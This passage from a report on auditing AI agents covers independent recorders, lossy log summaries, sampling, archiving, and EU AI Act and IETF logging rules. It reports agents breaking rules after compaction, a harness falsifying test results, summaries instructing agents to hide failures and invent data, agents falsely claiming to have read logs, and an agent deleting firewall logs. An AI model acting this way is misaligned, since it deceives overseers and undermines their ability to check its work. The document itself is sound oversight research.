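Dai and colleagues' ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step, and the recorder saved each version. The 1.08 figure is for a ledger with only one copy of each record. Nian and colleagues measured a system that can block actions as well as record them, and the ability to block may justify a longer delay.

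If PeerReview must eventually detect every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits the system to hundreds of computers. It is practical for larger networks if it only has to detect faults with high probability.

These figures don't include the cost of having an outside organization run the recorder, or the privacy risk of keeping a second copy of the agent's traffic, which may include customers' data. For a firm with sensitive data, these could matter more than a few milliseconds or some extra disk space.

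### Reasons, rejected options and the choice of what to record

A recorder outside the harness can show what the agent did, but it provides limited evidence of why. The proxy can save a model's written reasoning only if the provider sends it, and many providers send a summary instead. The operating system records the deletion of a backup but not the decision to delete it. If the model considered moving the backup and rejected the idea without writing anything down, no recorder would capture that option.

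Failed attempts are easier to capture. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the content and then gets a person's approval. A mail gateway would record only the approved email, which looks like a routine message. A recorder at the policy check would also record the blocked attempt, so the auditor could ask whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

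If a log shows no blocked attempts, an auditor may not know whether none occurred or none were recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that it could help to log explicit markers when a phase, such as an approval check, begins and ends. Two markers with nothing between them would be evidence that the check ran and blocked nothing. The researchers regard this as an open problem. The markers would be informative only if the audited party couldn't write or suppress them.

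Someone also has to decide which events and details the recorder captures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents' developers build logging that covers tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. It asks deployers, the organizations that use the agents, to configure the logging for their circumstances. Most agents' logs do not yet record all of this. Even if they did, developers and deployers would still choose what to capture, and their own conduct may later be in question.

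A recorder also can't observe everything on the list. It can save the document that an agent retrieved and the action that followed, but not the document's influence on the action. *Proof of Execution* has each recorded step declare all the inputs it depended on, such as tool results and retrieved passages, and allows for some chance that the declaration omits an input. An auditor could use the declaration to find the relevant documents, but she would still need an experiment, such as running the task again without one of them, to learn whether that document had made a difference.

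Whether a recorder reveals a false result can depend on which details it records. The first version of Dai and colleagues' ledger listed the processes that had started but not their exit codes. The team added the codes for the experiment in which the harness changed the test results. The earlier version would have shown that the tests ran and that the model received a passing result, but an auditor would have had no sign that the result was false.

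An operator who controls which details an independent recorder saves can limit what it reveals without altering its entries. An auditor can reduce this risk by specifying before the run which details the recorder must save, based on the claims she expects to test. If she waits until after an incident, she can only use what the recorder saved.

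## Who summarizes a record too large to read or keep?

A recorder that captured everything would produce more than an auditor could read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent and its subagents generated almost 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper. That is roughly ten million words, which would take a person about four months to read at 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week.

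Someone has to condense a record of that size, and increasingly an AI model does it. Even if the log is complete and accurate, the model still selects what goes into the summary.

Agents also condense their own records while they work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the message list grows too long, the harness has a model summarize it, drops most of the older messages and lets the agent continue from the summary. This process, called compaction, happened eight times in the 13-million-token run. If the harness saves only the shortened list, the summary is an auditor's only record of the dropped messages. When the harness also saves the original messages, researchers can compare them with the summary to measure what models lose when they condense an agent's work.

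### What summaries of agent runs leave out

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) examined cases where compaction had caused coding and web-browsing agents to make mistakes. In roughly 90 percent of them, the summary had left something out. In one case, an agent looking for a particular first name had three candidates: Tom, Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, so the agent never finished checking Tom, which was the right answer. An omission like this doesn't contradict the source, so a tool that checks summaries for contradictions won't find it.

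Summaries easily lose rules too. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents a rule early in a session, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of routine work, a user asked for something the rule prohibited. The seven models tested never broke a rule while the full history was visible, but they broke one in 30 percent of runs after a single compaction. For 81 of the compacted runs, three AI judges voted on whether the summary had kept the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it had survived and in 40 percent of the 63 where it had not.

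When the length limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent. An auditor who asks for one line per run can expect the rule to be left out at a similar rate. Without the rule, a breach can look like routine work, as it did in account A of the backup incident.

A summary can also preserve a fact that later stopped being true. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave agents invented office and coding tasks and kept a separate ledger of what they were allowed to do. In one run, a man approved the renaming of a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The agent's summary recorded the approval and a condition attached to it, but not the withdrawal. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and in two of those runs it renamed the folder. It never did so when Chu replaced the sentence about approval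 with neutral filler. An auditor who had only the summary would probably have counted the renaming as approved.

Such false permissions were rare. In one set of new runs, two AI readers confirmed them in 0.1 percent of summaries by one small model and 1.3 percent by another. These rates are minimums, because the readers checked only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. Of the 42 cases confirmed on tasks held back for testing, 18 followed a withdrawn approval.

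Chu also reports that OpenAI flagged compaction summaries containing instructions to hide failures and to invent missing data without disclosing it. These were 2.15 percent of the summaries one model wrote during training and 0.27 percent of another's. OpenAI says better grading reduced the rate in later training runs.

### Conclusions broader than the source

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. It counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the source's if it dropped a quantity such as "75 percent of patients", changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds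 of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in expert-written summaries of the same articles.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely, while using the least random setting made them less likely. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

A summary of a log could go wrong in the same way. It might shorten "The agent followed the backup rule in 16 of 20 clean-ups in March" to "The agent follows the backup rule", which omits the four violations, the total number of clean-ups and the month.

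The models in that study are now old, but there is newer evidence of a related problem. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on records of clinical trials and scored faithfulness from 1 to 3, with 3 the best. It reports an average of 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, the lowest of its six measures.

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) gave a model the raw logs of agents that used tools to answer questions, and asked it to explain what each agent had done. In a human evaluation of 26 explanations, 46 percent were judged unfaithful to the log, although 73 percent were rated favorably for completeness, so some explanations seemed thorough but misrepresented the run.

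### Summaries of summaries

With enough runs, even the summaries are too long to read and have to be summarized too. Anthropic did this when it began letting Claude operate computers by clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model condenses each interaction, sometimes hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. A model then combines many of these summaries into a report, usually on one user's activity.

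The second layer can reveal things that no single record shows. A request to click a button may be part of a software test, but thousands of such requests might be a scheme to defraud advertisers. Anthropic's staff compared the first-layer summaries with the originals. To decide whether there was harm, they judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough. The second-layer reports were harder to check because they contain broader inferences.

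Losses accumulate across layers. Suppose one model summarizes each run, another turns those summaries into monthly reports, and a third writes an annual report from the monthly ones. If each keeps an adverse event with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the event reaches the annual report with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51.$$

Almost half the adverse events disappear, although each summarizer kept four out of five of those it received.

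Real layers probably differ, because later ones often have to compress more. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, about a quarter of the events would survive. If one model wrote every layer and always kept the same kinds of event, whatever survived the first layer would survive the others too, so the overall figure would stay at 0.8. But the lost fifth would always consist of the same kinds of event. If the model treated breaches of company rules as minor, for example, no annual report would mention one.

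A later summarizer can't recover a detail from a summary that lacks it. *ConCise* (2026) expresses this using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If $Z$ is a detail in the log and $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ are successive summaries, then

$$I(Z;\sigma_3) \le I(Z;\sigma_2) \le I(Z;\sigma_1).$$

This holds if each summarizer sees only the previous summary and new material that doesn't repeat the detail. *ConCise* avoids repeated losses by adding new notes to a list without rewriting the old ones. The equivalent for an audit would be to write the annual report from the logs themselves, or at least from the first-layer summaries, which requires processing more text.

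Repeated rewriting can also distort the details that remain. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested this mainly by having models translate texts back and forth. Restrictive instructions and less random sampling reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

### Linking each claim to an entry

One remedy is to make every claim in a summary cite the log entries that support it. Vineis and colleagues built a system that does this by first dividing the agent's task into separate requirements. At each step of the run, a model proposes which requirements the agent treated as met and cites log entries showing what evidence the agent had. Ordinary software then rejects any citation to an entry that doesn't exist or is of the wrong type, and separates evidence in the agent's own words from evidence returned by a tool. After these checks, a model writes the explanation from the checked report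 instead of the raw log.

The checked reports matched 82 percent of the details in reports that a person had built from the same logs. A model that filled in the same form without the checks matched 6 percent under the same strict scoring. Human evaluators rejected none of the 32 explanations based on the checked reports as unfaithful.

Here is how such links might help with a summary of the backup incident.

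| Claim in the summary | Entry cited | Result of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent freed 50 GB | Disk readings before and after | Supported |
| The deletion had approval | The agent's message "Clean-up approved" | Only the agent's own words |
| The other disk was full | None | Unsupported |
| *No mention of the engineer on call* | | *Nothing to check* |

The links show that the second and third claims are weak, but they don't help with the last row, because an omission leaves no claim and so no citation to check.

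To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the log, pick important entries and look for them in the summary. Financial auditors test completeness the same way. AI judges are poor substitutes for a human auditor on this task. In tests by Vineis and colleagues, an AI judge identified only nine of the 25 explanations that people had judged incomplete.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes a way to automate part of the check. The method alters a chosen fact in the source and uses a language model to measure whether this changes how well the source supports the summary. If the support doesn't change, the summary probably omitted the fact. The method could distinguish omitted facts from included ones with four different models, but its results depended on how the source was worded, and someone still has to choose which facts to test.

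A citation may also lead to the wrong kind of entry. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making AI readers cite passages because this reduces false claims and helps people check the results. But a cited passage may not prove the claim. For example, one of Transect's built-in tools labels subagents by the instructions they received, and Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that a subagent may have done something else. In their 13-million-token run, 89 percent of the tokens came from delegated work.

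### Setting the questions first

The auditor can limit a summarizer's discretion by writing her questions before anyone reads the log. For the backup agent, she might ask:

- How many clean-ups were there, and in how many did temporary files free too little space?
- Which backups did the agent delete, and which entry shows a person's approval for each?
- Which parts of the log did the summarizer not read?

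A missing answer is easier to notice than a missing sentence in free text. The first question also provides the totals she needs to calculate violation rates.

The last question matters because summarizing a log is the kind of task on which Smyth and colleagues found that agents often falsely claim to have read everything. The auditor should therefore check the answer against a record of which entries the summarizer opened. Under the rules Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, a record that doesn't state its scope can't support any conclusion beyond what its maker observed.

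Fixing the questions also limits the choice of analysis, as drug trial protocols do. Pilditch and colleagues warn that an analyst can defensibly choose among many AI judges, instructions and ways of dividing up a log, and that these choices can together lead to findings nobody can reproduce. Their software has the analyst define the categories for a whole family of tests, then records the definitions and settings.

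A fixed question can still produce unreliable answers. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, studied automatic labels on the logs of eight models. Human review found that labels for whether an agent had verified its work were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29. Adeniji and colleagues recommend that each label come with its evidence, any human corrections, and a note of whether the question applied and whether the run was cut short.

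AI readers that judge transcripts well on one question may do poorly on another. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), AI readers generally tracked human grades on a random sample of transcripts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 could barely tell transcripts affected by tool failures from unaffected ones.

Questions written in advance will also miss problems that nobody expected. Anthropic gave the model in its monitoring system a list of harms, but also instructed it to flag clearly harmful activity outside the list. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. An auditor could likewise add an open question after her fixed ones.

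### Drawing a random sample

The auditor can avoid relying entirely on the summarizer by reading some of the raw records herself. If a share $p$ of the records is faulty and she draws $n$ at random, the probability of drawing at least one faulty record is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this to reach 95 percent, she needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Share of records that are faulty | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
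|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures assume independent draws from a complete list and a reader who recognizes every fault. They hardly depend on the size of the log, so sampling works well for common faults in very large logs. Finding no faults in 2,995 sampled records makes a fault rate of 0.1 percent or more unlikely, but a rate just below that would still mean almost 1,000 faults in a log of a million records.

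Sampling is impractical for finding a single faulty record, because the auditor would have to read 95 percent of the log to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Clustered faults can be easy to miss when an auditor samples whole runs. Suppose a million records come from 1,000 runs of equal length, and all 1,000 faulty records belong to one run. A random sample of individual records would still include a fault as often as the table shows. But a record often makes sense only in context, so the auditor may prefer to read whole runs. Three runs chosen at random contain 3,000 records but have only a 0.3 percent chance of including the faulty run.

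When an auditor draws individual records, a single entry may not reveal the fault. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACE* that the warning signs in long agent runs are often sparse, delayed and visible only in combination. An entry reading "backup deleted" looks routine unless the reader knows that no approval came before it. If the auditor recognized only half the faulty records she drew, she would need 5,990 draws instead of 2,995. If she also wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean records, she would have about 300 false alarms to investigate for every three real faults.

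At Anthropic, when reviewers agreed that a summary indicated a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of that user's interactions. This is a sensible way to confirm a suspicion while limiting how much private material people read. But it can't show how often the summaries miss violations, because users whose summaries look harmless are never sampled. To measure that, reviewers also have to sample runs in which the summarizer reported nothing.

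The operator should also seal the complete list before it learns which records the auditor will draw. Otherwise it could alter the selected records or remove unfavorable ones from the list.

### A second summarizer and a sealed original

The choice of summarizer can affect rule-breaking more than the choice of agent. When Chen had three models continue from one another's summaries, agents broke the rules in 7 to 13 percent of runs if GLM-5.1 had written the summary, and in 33 to 93 percent if DeepSeek or Claude had. GLM-5.1 itself broke the rules in 53 percent of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

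An auditor could therefore have models from two unrelated developers summarize the same log and read the entries on which they differ. If each model keeps an adverse event with probability 0.8 and they miss events independently, at least one keeps it with probability 0.96. But both models need to read the raw log. With two separate chains of three summaries each, the probability falls to 0.76, below the 0.8 for a single summary written from the original.

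The independence assumption is optimistic, since both models might treat the same event as routine. Two copies of one model are an even weaker check. Chu's AI readers were separate runs of the same Claude model, and they agreed with each other with a kappa of at least 0.82. When Chu labeled 60 of the items without seeing the AI labels, the kappa between Chu and the AI readers was 0.38. The developer of the audited system should not supply the only summarizer either, since the developer's model might share the agent's weaknesses. The same worry arose when an OpenAI model read the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

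Whoever writes the summary can store with it a hash of the raw log, the instructions, and the version of the model used. A later reader can then confirm which log the summary came from and have another model summarize that log. This lets readers check the summary for as long as the log exists, but it doesn't make the summary fair. Pilditch and colleagues also recommend keeping the judges' results, because running the same judges again may produce different labels.

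### When only the summary survives

Logs often don't last, because once any legal retention period has passed, an operator has good reasons to delete them: they are bulky and full of customers' data. The operator may keep only the short reports. If a dispute arises 20 years later, the summary may be the only account left, in which case nobody can check its claims or look for what it omitted.

The summarizer also has to guess what later readers will need. Chen and colleagues describe compaction as predicting which facts will matter without knowing what the agent will do next. Their system tests the prediction by letting the agent continue from the full history for a few steps while a model writes the summary, then checking that the summary contains what those steps relied on. In their tests, 88 to 100 percent of errors first showed up within three steps. An archive has no such early test.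 The amount of free space on another disk may matter to nobody in 2026 but could be the central fact in a 2046 lawsuit about the deleted backup.

Seals need to be renewed over such periods because hash functions weaken as attacks improve. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, once a widely used standard. An archive can renew a seal by computing a stronger hash of the same data and having it timestamped before the old function becomes unsafe, but it needs the data to do this. If the operator has deleted the log and kept only its hash, renewal can protect the old hash but can't restore the log's entries.

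Entries that survive may become hard to interpret. A log might record that an action "met P-7", but a later reader would need the version of that policy then in force and an explanation of what counted as approval. She might also need software that can open the file. The model might no longer be available, in which case she couldn't rerun the task to test why the agent acted. An archive therefore has to keep policies, field definitions and software documentation with the logs.

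Over decades, other AI systems will probably condense the collection again, to save space or to move it to a new format. Each new summary adds its own losses to those of earlier ones. A later system may also misread old terms whose meanings have changed, and nobody will be able to correct the mistake if the originals are gone. An archive can limit this damage by keeping the earliest surviving summary unchanged and adding new ones beside it.

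### How archivists decide what to keep

Archivists have long dealt with records too large to keep, and they call deciding what to preserve "appraisal." The US National Archives permanently keeps about 1 to 3 percent of the records the federal government creates.

Archivists have also argued about who should choose which records to keep. Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist writing in 1922, thought that archivists should not select records because their own interests would bias the collection. He wanted the office that created the records to decide, based on what it needed for its work. In the 1950s, the American archivist T. R. Schellenberg argued that archivists should choose, based on what the records reveal about the office and about people and events.

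Jenkinson's approach would let the operator of an AI agent choose which evidence of its conduct survives. He assumed officials would choose without thinking of posterity, but an operator that expects an audit has other motives. Schellenberg's approach gives the choice to an outsider, who may still misjudge what later generations will want to know.

In the United States, a federal agency proposes a schedule that sets how long it will keep each type of record, and the National Archives must approve the schedule before the agency can destroy anything under it. Because the schedule usually covers whole categories, officials have less opportunity to pick out embarrassing documents for destruction. An AI operator and an outside auditor could agree on a similar schedule before the runs take place.

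| Kept for decades | What it allows | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| An index of all runs, with dates, model versions, numbers of entries and hashes | Counting runs and noticing deletions | Show what happened in a deleted run |
| A random 1% of runs in full | Estimating how common a fault was, and checking old summaries | Preserve most individual incidents |
| All records connected with a reported incident | Reopening the case | Preserve incidents that nobody noticed |
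| Policies, definitions and software documentation | Interpreting what survives | Replace missing entries |

The random sample preserves evidence about the agent's general conduct, but many disputes concern a single event. If the operator had a million runs and one in 1,000 was faulty, the sample would contain about ten faulty runs, enough to show that the fault existed. But if a particular run mattered 20 years later, and nobody had reported it at the time, there would be a 99 percent chance that the operator had deleted it.

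### Is it better to keep everything?

Storage cost is a weaker reason to delete records than it once was. At about four bytes per token, the 13-million-token run would take 52 MB. A firm with 1,000 such runs a day would add 19 terabytes a year, which a large company could afford. Screenshots and copies of files would increase the total. The firm would also have to pay to secure the records, move them to new formats and keep them searchable for decades.

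Privacy is the stronger reason not to keep an agent's full log, which may contain private emails, medical details or passwords belonging to people who never agreed to decades of storage. The longer an operator keeps this data, the greater the chance of a breach or of someone using it for a new purpose. European data protection law generally bars organizations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, with an exception for archiving in the public interest.

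A short summary can still contain the most sensitive fact in a log, so replacing logs with summaries doesn't necessarily protect sensitive information. Sumers and colleagues report that Anthropic applies the same access controls to its summaries as to the original text.

But privacy can also serve as an excuse for deleting evidence. An outsider can't easily tell whether an operator removed a run to protect a customer or to hide a mistake. The operator could keep full logs under restricted access until auditors have drawn their samples, then delete them by type and age under the agreed schedule. This seems a better compromise than keeping everything forever or keeping only summaries. The operator would have to suspend deletion for any run under investigation.

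Encryption can preserve evidence that an entry was deleted. If each entry has its own key, as in the flight recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the operator can destroy the key and keep the encrypted entry in the chain. If no other copy exists, the contents are then unreadable, but the chain can still be verified. An auditor in 2046 could determine how many entries were deleted and check whether the schedule permitted each deletion, but not what the entries contained.

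## What do laws and standards say about who writes the record?

The EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but it lets them write the logs themselves. Most of the standards and guidance still in draft do the same. These documents can be compared by whether they require records, protect the integrity of those records, and require someone outside the audited party to write them. The last requirement matters because the audited party can leave events out of a log even if no one alters it afterward.

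### The EU's logging duties

The AI Act is law, but its logging duties do not apply yet. According to Zhao and colleagues, a July 2026 amendment set the duties to begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products in Annex I, such as toys.

Many agents will fall outside these rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that working in an Annex III field does not by itself make a system high-risk. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence decisions, unless they profile people. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but the agent that clears a company's disk space probably wouldn't be, so the Act would not require anyone to log its deletion of a backup.

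Three provisions deal with logs.

| Provision | Duty | Who must comply | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | The provider, which develops the system | None |
| Article 19 | Keep the logs under its control | The provider | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control | The deployer, which uses the system | Six months |

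The retention period must suit the system's purpose, so it can be longer than six months. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can also change it. If six months is long enough for a recruitment agent, the company may have lawfully deleted the log before a rejected applicant complains at seven months.

Article 12 does not mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against later changes to a log. The Act's cybersecurity rules cover attacks by unauthorized outsiders, not a company editing its own log.

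The Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to write the logs either. Articles 19 and 26(6) apply to logs that the company controls. Authorities can obtain a provider's logs, but they get only the company's account, with nothing to compare it to. Surapani and colleagues note that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the design to companies, so an independent recorder is optional.

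Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act describes only the purposes the log must serve, so two companies could comply with very different records.

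### The logging standards

Technical standards will supply much of the missing detail. Once the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies that follow the standard meet the legal requirements it covers.

In September 2026, the draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval, and the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Zhao and colleagues could not read either text, so it is unclear whether the standards address who writes the log. If the European standard lets providers write their own logs, a provider could follow it exactly and benefit from the presumption of conformity, even though nobody could show that its log was complete.

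### Two internet drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, circulates proposals as Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one, and each version expires after six months. A working-group draft has more standing than an individual submission because an IETF working group has adopted it as a basis for its work. Neither kind is a finished standard or creates a legal duty.

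In September 2026, a working group published the first version of AIMS, its draft on managing AI agents' identities. Zhao and colleagues report that the draft requires tamper-evident audit records and accepts a click on "confirm" in the agent's own interface as authorization only if the click is tied to a grant from the authorization server. The evidence that someone approved an action therefore does not come from the agent alone.

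AIMS is weaker on the actions themselves. Its minimum fields for an audit record include the action the agent requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. From those fields alone, an auditor could not tell whether an approved email went to the approved address.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) deals more directly with who writes the record. This draft, an individual submission to the IETF revised in August 2026, places agents on five trust levels, from L0 to L4. At L0 and L1, an agent may write its own records, and the first entry should declare that it does. From L2 upwards, a separate component such as a gateway should write the records and sign them with its own key. IETF documents define "should", unlike "must", as allowing exceptions for good reasons.

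The levels measure how well an agent has proved its identity, not how much damage it could do. A payment agent at L1 may therefore record its own actions, while an L2 agent that only answers customers' questions should have an independent recorder. Basing the requirement on the consequences of an agent's actions would make more sense.

The draft's idea of independence is also too broad. One of its examples is an outside monitoring system that receives notifications of actions. If the agent sends those notifications, it can leave one out, and the monitor's record will be incomplete even if it accurately logs everything it receives. Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of the software, but the operator who configures it could have one.

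A more useful requirement for high-risk systems is to write a log entry before running any action that changes something outside the agent. If a policy check blocks an action, an entry written before the attempt is better evidence that the check worked than one written later. But an agent that writes its own record could still leave the action out entirely.

Companies should not rely on the draft's legal references. It gives August 2026 as the start date for the EU duties, although the July amendment had already postponed them, and it wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on system lifecycles and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, when both are about logging.

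### Guidance from governments and experts

Cybersecurity agencies have gone further in separating agents from their logs. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a company that gives an agent broad access so it can install software updates. A user outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs.

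To prevent this, the agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review every request to delete them. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. The guidance is not binding, and one operator could run all of the monitoring systems.

The US standards body NIST has so far only raised the issue. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". In asking this, they assume that agents will do the logging. The paper does not require logs that agents cannot tamper with, although Surapani and colleagues describe it as calling for them.

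The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NIST center behind the project, the NCCoE, reports in *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that it has since published a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a principle of auditability, under which authorized parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Its experts see regulators converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct those decisions. Of these three features, the text of Article 12 clearly supports only automatic logging. When several agents work together, the experts expect whoever coordinates them to keep their logs coherent, so the coordinator could also be audited.

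### Outside the agent or outside the operator?

A recorder can be independent of an agent while the operator still controls it, so the question about the writer needs two columns.

| Document | Status | Requires records | Protects integrity | Writer outside the agent | Writer outside the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties from 2027 and 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not in Article 12 | Not required | Not required |
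| AIMS | Working-group draft | Yes | Yes | For approvals | Not required |
| Draft by Sharif | Individual submission | Yes | Yes | Recommended from L2 | Not required |
| Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Non-binding advice | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Not required |
| Concept paper by Booth and colleagues | Request for comments | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Expert recommendations | Recommended | Recommended | Not specified | Not specified |

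Following the six agencies' advice would help a company catch an agent that misreports its work, but it would be much less help to a customer who suspects the company itself.

### Confirmations in financial auditing

Financial auditors routinely obtain evidence from outside the company they audit. If a company claims to have €5 million in the bank, the auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance. Zhao and colleagues note that auditors also use such confirmations to test whether the books are complete. If the bank reports a loan that isn't in the books, that suggests entries are missing.

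When an auditor asks a bank to confirm a company's balance, the bank should reply directly to the auditor so that the company cannot alter the answer. The Italian dairy company Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America declared that a letter confirming almost €4 billion in a subsidiary's account was a forgery. Likewise, someone auditing an AI agent who wants the model provider's copy of the agent's traffic should get it from the provider, not from the operator.

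The comparison with a bank fails in several ways. A bank has a strong reason to keep accurate balances, because it owes the money. A website that an agent visits may have little reason to log the visit and no duty to answer an auditor's questions. As with signed receipts, no outside party can confirm what an agent did on its operator's own disk.

Scale is another difference, since a company may have five banks, but an agent could contact hundreds of services in an afternoon. To write to those services, the auditor first needs a list of them, which may come from the agent's own log. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company has a bank account they don't know about.

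Confirmations also work best for simple facts that both sides define the same way, such as a balance on a given date. A storage company could confirm that it received a request to delete a backup, but it wouldn't know whether the operator's internal rules allowed the agent to make it.

### A second writer for consequential actions

Zhao and colleagues propose that standards call for each operator to name a second writer, such as a gateway or an authorization server, for every class of consequential action, and to compare the two records routinely.

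| Action | Possible second writer | Fields to keep | What the record can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email outside the firm | Mail gateway | Sending program, recipient, attachment hash, time | Whether a person approved it |
| Approving an action | Authorization server | Approver, permitted action and its details, time | Whether the approver understood it |
| Making a payment | The firm's bank | Account, payee, amount, time | Whether the agent or an employee made it, if they share access |
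| Deleting a backup held elsewhere | Storage company | File, requesting account, time | Why the agent deleted it |

The firm may own both the gateway and the authorization server, so they are better for checking the agent than for checking the firm. A standard based on this proposal should therefore require operators to state whose conduct each second writer can help check.

Buyers can act before a standard exists. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer's own auditor can obtain it. A large customer could write requirements on both points into its contract.

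Cost is one objection. Many firms already have a mail gateway and all have a bank, so those records would add little expense. But a firm with one IT employee has no second team to run a gateway and would have to pay an outside company. Many firms would also need to give each agent its own account. Otherwise, their second records would leave the same doubt as the unexplained fourth email in the March case. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

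Limiting the duty to consequential actions makes it less burdensome, but someone has to decide which actions count, and an operator could define the classes narrowly. Actions that look harmless separately can also do harm together. For example, an agent might read staff calendars, travel bookings and expense claims, each with permission, and infer from them that an employee is seriously ill. Surapani and colleagues warn that checks on individual tool calls miss this problem, and they found no mechanism that limits what an agent may combine for a given task. If the firm treated reading as inconsequential, the second writer would record none of it.

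A second record also creates a confidentiality risk, because it gives intruders another copy of sensitive data to find. Zhao and colleagues propose that the second writer keep only the fields needed to test the claim, with limits on access and retention. For the March email claim, the gateway would need the attachment's hash but not the attachment.

This seems a good compromise, although a short record helps mainly with questions that someone anticipated. If a dispute later arose over the contents of an attachment, the hash couldn't reveal them, but it could show whether a file the firm produced was the one the agent had sent.

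Hashing the addresses in a log does not remove the data protection problem, because anyone who suspects that an agent wrote to a particular address can hash it and look for a match. Sharif's draft bars raw inputs and outputs from the log but notes that hashed entries may still contain personal data. When someone is entitled to have their data erased, the operator must replace the entry with a marker that records the deletion and keeps the old entry's hash. If a second writer holds the same data, it may have to erase its copy too, and the auditor would then lose both accounts of the action.

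European law allows organizations to refuse to erase data they need to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. A second record that a firm keeps voluntarily is therefore easier to challenge than one the law requires. If legislators want these records to survive until an audit, they should explicitly require firms to keep them and specify which fields the second writer must keep and for how long.
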